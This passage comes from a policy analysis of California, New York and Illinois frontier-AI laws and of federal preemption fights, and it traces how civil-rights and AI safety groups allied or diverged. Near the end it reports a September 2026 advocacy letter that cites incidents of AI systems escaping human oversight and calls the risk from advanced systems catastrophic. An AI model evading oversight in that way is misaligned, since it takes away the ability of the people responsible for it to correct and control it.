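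TechEquity's advocacy arm, which had not registered a position on SB 1047, registered support for SB 53, as did SEIU California. Both were sponsoring AB 1018, the 2025 algorithmic-discrimination bill, and had good reason to save their time and political capital for it. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which later sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, also registered support for SB 53. The sponsors of California's main bills on automated decisions in 2025 and 2026 therefore all supported SB 53, but no AI safety group sponsored any of their bills.

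Oakland Privacy fully supported SB 53, after supporting SB 1047 only conditionally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had wanted almost all of SB 1047 deleted, is not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 53. Wiener had left out the criminal penalties and the rule on cloud customers' records that EFF particularly disliked. That may have removed EFF's reasons to oppose the bill without giving the group a reason to support it.

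| Type of group | On the SB 53 support list, September 11, 2025 | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic-justice, civil-rights and women's groups | TechEquity Action; Rights4Girls | ACLU California Action; Equal Rights Advocates; Greenlining Institute; Center on Race and Digital Justice; National Organization for Women; Latino Community Foundation |
| Unions | California Federation of Labor Unions; SEIU California; Iron Workers district council | SAG-AFTRA |
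| Privacy, consumer and digital-rights groups | Oakland Privacy; Center for AI and Digital Policy; Center for Digital Democracy; Public Interest Privacy Center | Consumer Reports; Center for Democracy and Technology; Electronic Frontier Foundation |

Of the 13 organisations that supported AB 2930 in July 2024, only TechEquity and Economic Security California Action are on the list for SB 53. The other eleven include most of the groups that work mainly on discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. It is more surprising that the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation are missing, since both had backed SB 1047. But the National Organization for Women backed SB 1047 only once the bill was with the governor, and the SB 53 list dates from before the final vote, so it could easily miss similar late support.

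No civil-rights group registered opposition to SB 53. The nine opponents were all business associations, and four of them would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments. In June 2024, 21 business associations had opposed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two allies argued that a law based on a developer's revenue would miss small companies with dangerous models. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and quoted Newsom's working group in support.

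Another opponent, the business group Chamber of Progress, made a version of the diversion claim. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), it wrote that the bill would have developers prepare for hypothetical risks "rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". But the group had also opposed AB 2930, which dealt with harms of that kind, so its letter is weak evidence of what civil-rights advocates thought.

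### The letter about social media

On September 24, with SB 53 on Newsom's desk, 23 organisations asked him to sign it. The first signatories listed were Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns for safer social media. In their letter (Encode, 2025), the organisations wrote that policymakers had failed to see what was coming fifteen years earlier, and that social media platforms had "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation of young people". They added that some of the companies that built those platforms were now racing to build advanced AI.

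Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, former Facebook employees, had gone public about harm to young users without special legal protection. The groups argued that with the protection of a law like SB 53, the two could have warned policymakers years earlier, and that published safety plans would have shown what the platforms were doing, or refusing to do, to protect the public. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure and whistleblower rules in general, since it doesn't depend on believing that AI could escape human control.

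The argument is weaker for the harms SB 53 covers. The law covers single incidents that could cause more than 50 casualties or enormous damage. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to harm herself would fall far below that threshold. If it did this to a hundred teenagers separately, that would probably still not count as a single incident. The groups noted that millions of young people already use products containing the most advanced models, and inferred that those models must be safe for the public. But SB 53 does not require developers to test whether a model is safe for children.

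The middle of the letter largely repeats a letter the Secure AI Project had sent to legislators earlier. Both go through the working group's findings on transparency, testing, incident reports and whistleblowers, in the same order and often in the same words. One passage of the September letter still has companies reporting incidents to the attorney general, although the final bill had them report to the emergency office. The campaign had added a new opening and ending about children to an existing case for the bill. Nothing suggests that the child-safety groups had shaped its contents.

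The letter also brought in few new allies, since 18 of its 23 signatories were already on the committee's list for September 11. The five additions included Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. The letter showed Newsom that the signatories still cared about the bill after the September cuts. The list could not show this because many of the groups on it might not have had time to react to the new text.

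The signatories do not mention discrimination, hiring, housing or credit. TechEquity did not sign, nor did any union or large civil-rights organisation. The closest thing to a civil-rights group among the signatories is Rights4Girls, which campaigns against violence towards girls. Another signatory is the Parents Television and Media Council, founded by a conservative activist. Child safety attracts people who might never join a campaign about racial bias in software, so it is useful to a sponsor seeking votes from both parties.

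Newsom signed the bill five days later, on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The letter may have reassured him, but he already had strong reasons to sign, because the bill followed the advice of a group he had appointed and its drafters had removed most of what the industry disliked.

### New York's RAISE Act

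New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote it. Their version was stricter than SB 53 and closer to SB 1047, because it forbade companies to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and extended whistleblower protection to contractors. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation of the bill's transparency rules and $30 million for later ones.

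Hochul signed the RAISE Act six months later, in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. In October, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested that matching laws in New York and California might better withstand attempts at federal preemption. The amending bill, S.8828, closely aligned the act with SB 53. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, kept the 72-hour deadline, and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

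New York's bill files do not list supporters and opponents as California's committee analyses do, so the coalition behind the RAISE Act is harder to reconstruct. Parents were a visible part of it. In December 2025, more than 150 of them wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill without changes, but she signed it only with changes.

New York's civil-rights advocates had other bills to support. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act, S1169, would require independent audits of systems that make consequential decisions and let people sue over discrimination. Bores had also introduced a bill against algorithmic discrimination, A768, which resembled Colorado's 2024 law. Neither became law in 2025.

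Bores wrote both kinds of bill, so he probably did not see them as competitors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was in a similar position in California, where she wrote AB 2930 while her committee strengthened SB 1047. It is less clear what civil-rights organisations thought of the RAISE Act. Judging by the bills' contents, they had a stronger reason to work on S1169, which offered rejected tenants and job applicants a way to sue, than on a bill about weapons and cyberattacks. Even if they did put S1169 first, that would not mean they disliked the RAISE Act.

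### How Illinois dropped its child-protection rules

In Illinois, child safety was part of the proposed law itself. In early 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored a bill that would require both frontier developers and large chatbot companies to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan" (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*). A similar House bill, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, would have made large AI companies report safety incidents involving children to the attorney general.

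Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 and two other measures at a hearing on April 9. The three aimed to protect children and reduce risks to cybersecurity, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). Edly-Allen drew the same lesson from social media as California's coalition, telling colleagues that "we cannot afford to get AI wrong". *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, also wanted guardrails for minors. By then a child-safety argument for regulating AI had support from both parties in Springfield.

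But in May Edly-Allen abandoned the combined bill for SB 315, which covered only catastrophic risks. She said negotiations had produced "recommendations and red lines" (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*), but did not say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the version with child protections, so it probably did not insist on removing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed SB 315.

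The Senate dealt with children in other parts of an eight-bill package, which also covered privacy and consumer protection. One of the bills, SB 316, concerned AI companions. The technology trade group NetChoice told House members on May 27 that SB 316 would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime" (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*). It had testified against SB 315 the day before. Separating the two subjects let legislators pass the frontier bill without settling the dispute over chatbots, but it also left the version OpenAI backed with nothing specifically for children.

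SB 315 otherwise resembles California's law, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Large developers must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

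### The argument over audits

The audits were the most contested part of the Illinois bill. Before the Senate passed the bill in May, legislators specified who could act as an auditor and gave companies until 2028 (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). At a House hearing a few days later, one opponent still objected that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist" (NPR Illinois, 2026, *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"*). NetChoice called the requirement "critically flawed" and its timetable unrealistic (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Didech defended the requirement, saying that small specialist firms and the large international accountancies could do the work (The X Radio).

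Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, said that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. That argument is weak because the audit requirement starts at $500 million in annual revenue. His better argument was that many more AI companies might earn that much in the future. He also feared that Illinois was departing from the common framework the industry wanted, Schweikert reported.

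Auditors will check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, thought this was too little. He said a company could do everything it had promised "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). He wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release.

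Civil-rights advocates have had similar trouble with audits of hiring software. An audit that only confirms that an employer followed its own policy would not reveal that the software rejects qualified women. In both fields, advocates want an independent auditor to test the system against an outside standard. The two groups might have supported each other on this in Springfield, but press accounts of the SB 315 hearings don't name any civil-rights group.

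The bill's known backers were the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Transparency Coalition, a group that wants companies to disclose more about their AI. People in Illinois can also record a position by filing a witness slip with a committee, so reporters may have missed smaller supporters. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as reserving the regulation of AI to the state, whereas SB 53 blocked only local rules on frontier models. If courts read the Illinois provision that broadly, Chicago could not pass its own law on hiring software, as New York City has done, and a frontier law would have blocked one way of fighting discrimination. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the provision to frontier models, and civil-rights groups in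 the negotiations would have had a strong reason to ask for that.

### Illinois's earlier law on hiring

Illinois already had a law on AI in employment, HB 3773, which Pritzker signed on August 9, 2024. It amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination law, to forbid employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) described it as much less far-reaching than the law Colorado had passed that spring.

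As introduced, HB 3773 barred employers who used predictive software from considering zip codes as a stand-in for race, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. American neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, so software that rejects applicants from certain zip codes can exclude many Black applicants without recording anyone's race. Representative Jaime Andrade, who wrote the bill with Representative Abdelnasser Rashid, warned in his office's *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination* that AI could "easily circumvent" existing anti-discrimination measures. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the House approved the bill by 106 votes to none.

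| | HB 3773 (2024) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main authors | Andrade and Rashid | Edly-Allen and Didech |
| Outside support mentioned in public accounts | Unnamed "advocates for fair employment" and data security experts | Secure AI Project, Transparency Coalition, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Business groups | The Illinois Chamber of Commerce later worked with the state on putting the law into practice | TechNet, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network objected to the audits |
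| Responsible agency | Department of Human Rights | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency also receives incident reports |

Illinois House Democrats mentioned the fair-employment advocates in a statement but did not name them, so it is impossible to say whether any of them later worked on SB 315. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch supported both HB 3773 and SB 315. He co-sponsored the first, and in 2026 he set up the working group through which House Democrats considered the AI bills.

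HB 3773 took effect on January 1, 2026, but as of that April the state had still not adopted rules to implement it. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce complained that companies could not tell how to comply. The delay can also hurt job applicants, since an employer can more easily excuse a violation when the state has not explained the law. The department responsible for the delay has no part in enforcing SB 315, so the delay is not evidence that the frontier bill took resources from the hiring law.

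Illinois also passed a broader civil-rights bill in 2026, SB 3777, which bars employers from using methods that have the effect of discriminating, whatever their intent. It became law on July 31, less than four weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The bill's summary does not mention AI, but a rule about the effects of an employer's methods ought to apply to biased software.

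### How frontier bills changed after SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
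| Largest penalties | 10% of a model's development cost, then 30% (June 2024 version) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have had the state overrule a company that wanted to release a dangerous model, but the three laws that followed mostly require the company to explain its decision. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the amendments to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. It told legislators that the earlier bill had suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates" and that the new duties would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

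OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, but it told Illinois senators that California, New York and Illinois could lead the way to a common national approach. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had in effect created a national framework. Because developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, they have a reason to support the next state's frontier bill if it copies the last one, and to resist additions such as audits or child protection.

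Algorithmic-discrimination bills have had no such advantage. They apply to employers, landlords, banks and hospitals, most of which gain nothing from being able to say they follow a national standard for AI. Bauer-Kahan lost the support of Microsoft and Workday as she strengthened AB 2930, and no large group of companies replaced them. Wiener, by contrast, dropped duties from his legislation and gained Anthropic's support. Business opposition fell from 21 groups to nine, which probably helped SB 53 more than new advocates did, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 even though unions, actors and women's groups supported it.

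Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, called the Illinois law a positive development but worried that such modest standards might get "locked in as the long-term norm". California may soon test whether that happens. On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the state's best-known algorithmic-discrimination bills, introduced AB 1, a frontier bill meant to build on SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the sharpest critics of algorithmic-discrimination laws, had opposed Texas's bill on high-risk AI but strongly endorsed AB 1 a day after its introduction. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that it "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been".

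## The campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could preempt, or override, any of the state laws described so far. Members of Congress and the White House have tried several times since May 2025 to preempt state AI laws. Many more civil-rights advocates have signed statements with AI safety advocates against these attempts than in support of any state bill. The attempts have also strained the alliance, because a federal deal could protect one group's laws and give up the other's.

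### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in a letter to senators from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025). That included both laws on frontier AI models and laws against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law would have stayed on the books but been unenforceable, as would California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act if legislators had still passed them.

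Opponents thought the ban would also weaken older laws. An attorney general who suspects a lender's software of racial bias has to find out how it works. That might be impossible without state disclosure rules, even if general anti-discrimination law still applied.

In the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to House leaders, about 140 organisations made this argument on May 19, five days after the committee approved the ban. About 20 of them work mainly against discrimination, including the Leadership Conference, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Greenlining Institute and TechEquity. Dozens of unions and consumer groups also signed, as did two AI safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Most of the letter is about present harms such as biased medical decisions and chatbots that hold sexual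 conversations with children. One sentence also mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons".

The Distributed AI Research Institute also signed, although its founder had criticised the 2023 pause letter and its head of research had criticised SB 1047. The institute was willing to sign a text with Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, when both opposed the same provision. The letter mentioned biological weapons only in passing, which does not show that either critic had changed her mind. The signatories acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

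The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a June 25 letter from nearly the same organisations, called this "budgetary blackmail" and told senators that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. Encode and ARI signed again. In July the coalition sent a similar letter to President Trump, whose administration was reportedly planning to include preemption in its AI Action Plan.

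The Leadership Conference and 59 other organisations sent senators a separate letter on June 12. The signatories included the ACLU, the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, none of which had signed the joint letter in May. No AI safety group signed the June letter. The signatories wrote about discrimination, fraud and facial recognition, and did not mention frontier models. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and the signatories feared that the moratorium would stop those states from enforcing them. Six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. The signatories wanted senators to remove the moratorium altogether because it "cannot be saved through edits".

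The Leadership Conference also signed the joint letters, so this separate letter was not a sign of a rift. In it, the ACLU and the NAACP could oppose the ban without endorsing anyone's view of biological weapons, and civil-rights organisations could explain the danger to Colorado's law in more detail than in a letter for 140 groups.

State legislators wrote their own letters. On May 20, more than 30 California legislators objected to the ban, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The signatories included Bauer-Kahan and Jerry McNerney, who had written bills on automated decisions, and Scott Wiener, who had written bills on frontier models. However, the office listed only harms to children, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images. As in the campaign for SB 53, people with different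 priorities could agree on child safety.

Two weeks later, 260 legislators from all fifty states asked Congress to drop the moratorium. They included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reported that Encode and ARI helped to organise the letter, along with two child-safety groups and the Transparency Coalition. AI safety groups had not worked for Colorado's law in Denver, but they now helped protect it, along with their own bills, from Congress.

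On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It is hard to say how much the advocates' letters contributed. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that state legislators and attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also objected, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted it alongside the Leadership Conference. The vote left states free to keep legislating. That same month Wiener proposed new transparency rules for frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

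### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump supported the idea and called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

The coalition reused much of its earlier text and drew many more signatories, for a total of more than 250, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The full list, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), has more than 20 groups that work mainly against discrimination and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI. The AI Now Institute, whose managing director had given SB 1047 qualified praise, also signed.

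ARI is not on that list, but that month it published a letter from state legislators opposing the measure. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* puts the number of signatories at more than 290, though the party totals add up to 280. In December, congressional negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. In the executive order he signed on December 11, he singled out Colorado's law, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can have the government challenge it in court. An earlier draft of the order, described by JURIST, provided for a task force to bring such challenges. In April 2026, shortly after xAI sued, the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law in court.

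Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, called the executive order "another free pass for tech companies" in *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* (2025). In a joint statement, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, other civil-rights organisations argued that the order would leave people, disproportionately Black people and other people of colour, exposed to discriminatory and unsafe products.

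The moratorium had threatened both anti-discrimination laws and frontier laws in the same sentence. The order's objection to Colorado's law was narrower and does not apply to a frontier law, because a developer can publish its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons without comparing how the model treats racial groups. Somebody who shared the administration's objection could therefore still accept a frontier law, which began to matter in 2026.

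### The offer of a federal frontier law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at cyberattacks. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI. AI safety advocates now had some prospect of a federal law on the subject they cared about most, while civil-rights advocates did not.

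On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

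On paper, the draft threatened frontier laws more than laws on hiring or housing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws. But the draft would have given AI safety advocates a national law in exchange, and civil-rights advocates no new protection. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the Leadership Conference's technology centre, said at a press conference hosted by ARI that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable". She said people would lose jobs, homes and health care to faulty systems.

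The AI safety groups that publicly responded to the offer rejected it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake," arguing that it would turn a minimum standard for state regulation into a maximum and keep states from dealing with new harms. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, against a ban on state laws. Carson had been more flexible a year earlier, when he said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework.

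Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify taking powers from the states. He told Roll Call that existing state laws did far more than the draft for child safety and consumer protection. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its broad preemption made it "net-negative as written". Both rejected the draft's terms but did not rule out supporting a better deal.

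Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a joint letter of June 18, contains the most detailed argument that civil-rights laws were also in danger. Its signatories argued that no one could separate a model's development from its use, because a company has to train a model not to help with a biological weapon, just as it has to train lending software not to deny loans because of race. A company could therefore describe almost any rule about a system's behaviour as a rule about development. Even if the company would eventually lose in court, a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to bring the case.

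This argument is strong when applied to a law like Colorado's original one, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It is weaker when applied to the replacement, because an employer can tell applicants about its software or have a person review a rejection without anyone retraining a model.

The June 18 letter has about 140 signatures. About ten are from groups that work mainly against discrimination, including TechEquity, UnidosUS and the National Women's Law Center. The Alliance for Secure AI is the only prominent AI safety group. The Leadership Conference, ARI and Encode did not sign, but the first two had already attacked the draft in public, so the signature count understates the opposition.

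State legislators again crossed the divide more easily than the organisations did. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 203 of them, from 42 states, asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) credits Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Ohio Republican Louis Blessing with leading the effort. The signatories included authors of most of the main bills of both kinds:

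| State | Algorithmic-discrimination bills | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|
| California | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | None |
| Colorado | Robert Rodriguez | None |
| Connecticut | James Maroney | None |
| Illinois | Abdelnasser Rashid | Mary Edly-Allen, Daniel Didech |
| New York | Kristen Gonzalez, Alex Bores | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes |

Preemption takes power from state legislators, which gives them a reason to sign a letter against it whatever they think of AI bias or catastrophic risk. Their letter lists discrimination against workers and homebuyers among the harms that states should be free to address. It also mentions new cyber risks, but not mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, although an AI safety group helped to organise it.

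After seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stronger rules on audits. Several AI safety advocates welcomed it in *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Bullock now called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still hoped for changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

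These statements are the closest that AI safety advocates have publicly come to accepting a deal. None of those quoted mentioned civil rights, and Trahan's office did not quote a civil-rights organisation. A sponsor's press release collects praise, so it is poor evidence of how many people objected. But it shows that narrower preemption was enough to win the support, or near-support, of some of the draft's critics, while civil-rights advocates still had no federal protections to welcome. On August 4, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported their concern that new federal policies could keep states from regulating discriminatory AI.

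### Two letters, two months apart

On July 16, 2026, between the draft and the revised bill, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) wrote to a commission of House Democrats studying AI. The Conference wanted any federal law to require bias testing and independent audits in housing, employment, credit, health care and other fields, to let people sue, and to contain no preemption language.

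About half of the 30 signatories work mainly against discrimination, and ARI is the only AI safety group among them. No AI safety group had publicly backed similar demands in Sacramento or Denver. ARI also went further than in 2025, when it only opposed a ban. Still, signing was easy, because a party commission cannot pass a law and ARI did not have to give up anything.

Two months later, ARI led its own letter, sent to Senate leaders on September 16 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories cited incidents over the summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight, and described the most advanced systems as a catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk. They wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards, and wanted mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models both before release and before companies use them internally. They wrote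 that Congress should set a floor, let states go further, and not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Twenty organisations signed:

- **AI safety groups:** the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project.
- **Consumer, democracy and technology-policy groups:** Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project.
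- **Others:** CommonDefense.us, Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Humans in Control and the Institute for Family Studies.

Five people signed as individuals: Assemblymember Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Girish Sastry of Guidelight, and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

The Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the NAACP, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Lawyers' Committee and TechEquity did not sign the letter. Consumer Reports, which had supported AB 2930 and Colorado's 2024 law, is probably the signatory with the strongest record on algorithmic discrimination. Common Cause, another signatory, has a seat on the Leadership Conference's board. No organisation that works mainly against discrimination signed, and the letter does not mention discrimination, hiring or housing. It mentions child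 safety as one of several subjects that deserve attention later.

| Joint letter | Signatories | AI safety groups | Groups working mainly against discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2025, to the House | About 140 | ARI, Encode | About 20 |
| June 12, 2025, Leadership Conference to the Senate | 60 | None | More than 20 |
| June 25, 2025, to the Senate | About 140 | ARI, Encode | About 20 |
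| November 19, 2025, on the defence bill | More than 250 | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | More than 20 |
| June 18, 2026, on the Great American AI Act | About 140 | Alliance for Secure AI | About 10 |
| July 16, 2026, Leadership Conference to House Democrats | 30 | ARI | About 15 |
| September 16, 2026, ARI to the Senate | 20, and 5 individuals | 7 | None |

Civil-rights and AI safety groups signed together in large numbers when they only had to oppose something, but when they set out what a federal law should contain, each side wrote its own list and few of the other's members signed it. ARI, Demand Progress and Public Citizen are the only organisations on both the July and the September lists. The last column leaves out unions and general consumer and privacy groups, and another reader might classify a few organisations differently, but these choices do not change the pattern.

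The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project signed the September letter but none of the others in the table. ARI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI were the only AI safety groups to sign the earlier letters. The alliance on preemption therefore included a much wider range of civil-rights groups than AI safety groups.

### Why the two groups value state law differently

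In the same month as ARI's letter, the Leadership Conference's technology centre published the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues. Damon Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, contributed an essay whose title calls state law "critical" to protecting civil rights. In July, the Leadership Conference had given its main reason for opposing preemption. The Trump administration is trying to abolish federal disparate impact liability, which lets people sue over a practice that harms a protected group even if nobody intended the harm. Without it, victims of biased software would have to prove that a company had discriminated on purpose, which is nearly impossible, and companies would be better off not knowing whether their software was biased.

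A state can keep the older rule, as Illinois did for employers in SB 3777. State law is therefore a refuge from the federal government for civil-rights advocates. To win their support, a deal that preempted state law would have to include protections the current administration opposes.

AI safety advocates need state laws less than civil-rights advocates do. A biological weapon made with a model's help is equally dangerous in every state, and one strong federal law could do nationwide everything that SB 53 does in California. They value state laws partly because Congress has not acted, so a good enough federal offer could persuade them to give up those laws. They could accept it without betraying their civil-rights allies, since a bill that preempted only laws on frontier models would leave Colorado's law in place. But civil-rights advocates would then have to fight the next attempt at preemption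 without some of their allies.

By early December 2026 there were three major federal proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, a further revision of the FRONTIER Act, now leaves states with roughly the authority the September 16 signatories wanted, but it lacks the binding safety standards they put first. None of the proposals has become law, and negotiators could still offer preemption in exchange for votes.

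## Do frontier bills draw attention away from present harms?

In the fight over preemption, Congress could strike a bargain with one group of advocates at the other's expense. The diversion claim is that work on present harms suffers even without a bargain, because attention, money and legislative effort are limited. Critics who make this claim may mean that the public worries less about present harms, that journalists write less about them, that legislators spend less time and political capital on them, or that advocates' money and staff go elsewhere. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, SB 1047 could have drawn heavy press coverage in 2024 without reducing the number of votes for AB 2930.

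Experiments count against the claim about public concern, and studies of news coverage offer little support for the claim about the press. Business opposition explains the failure of AB 2930 in California's legislature better than SB 1047 does. There is too little evidence on money to conclude much.

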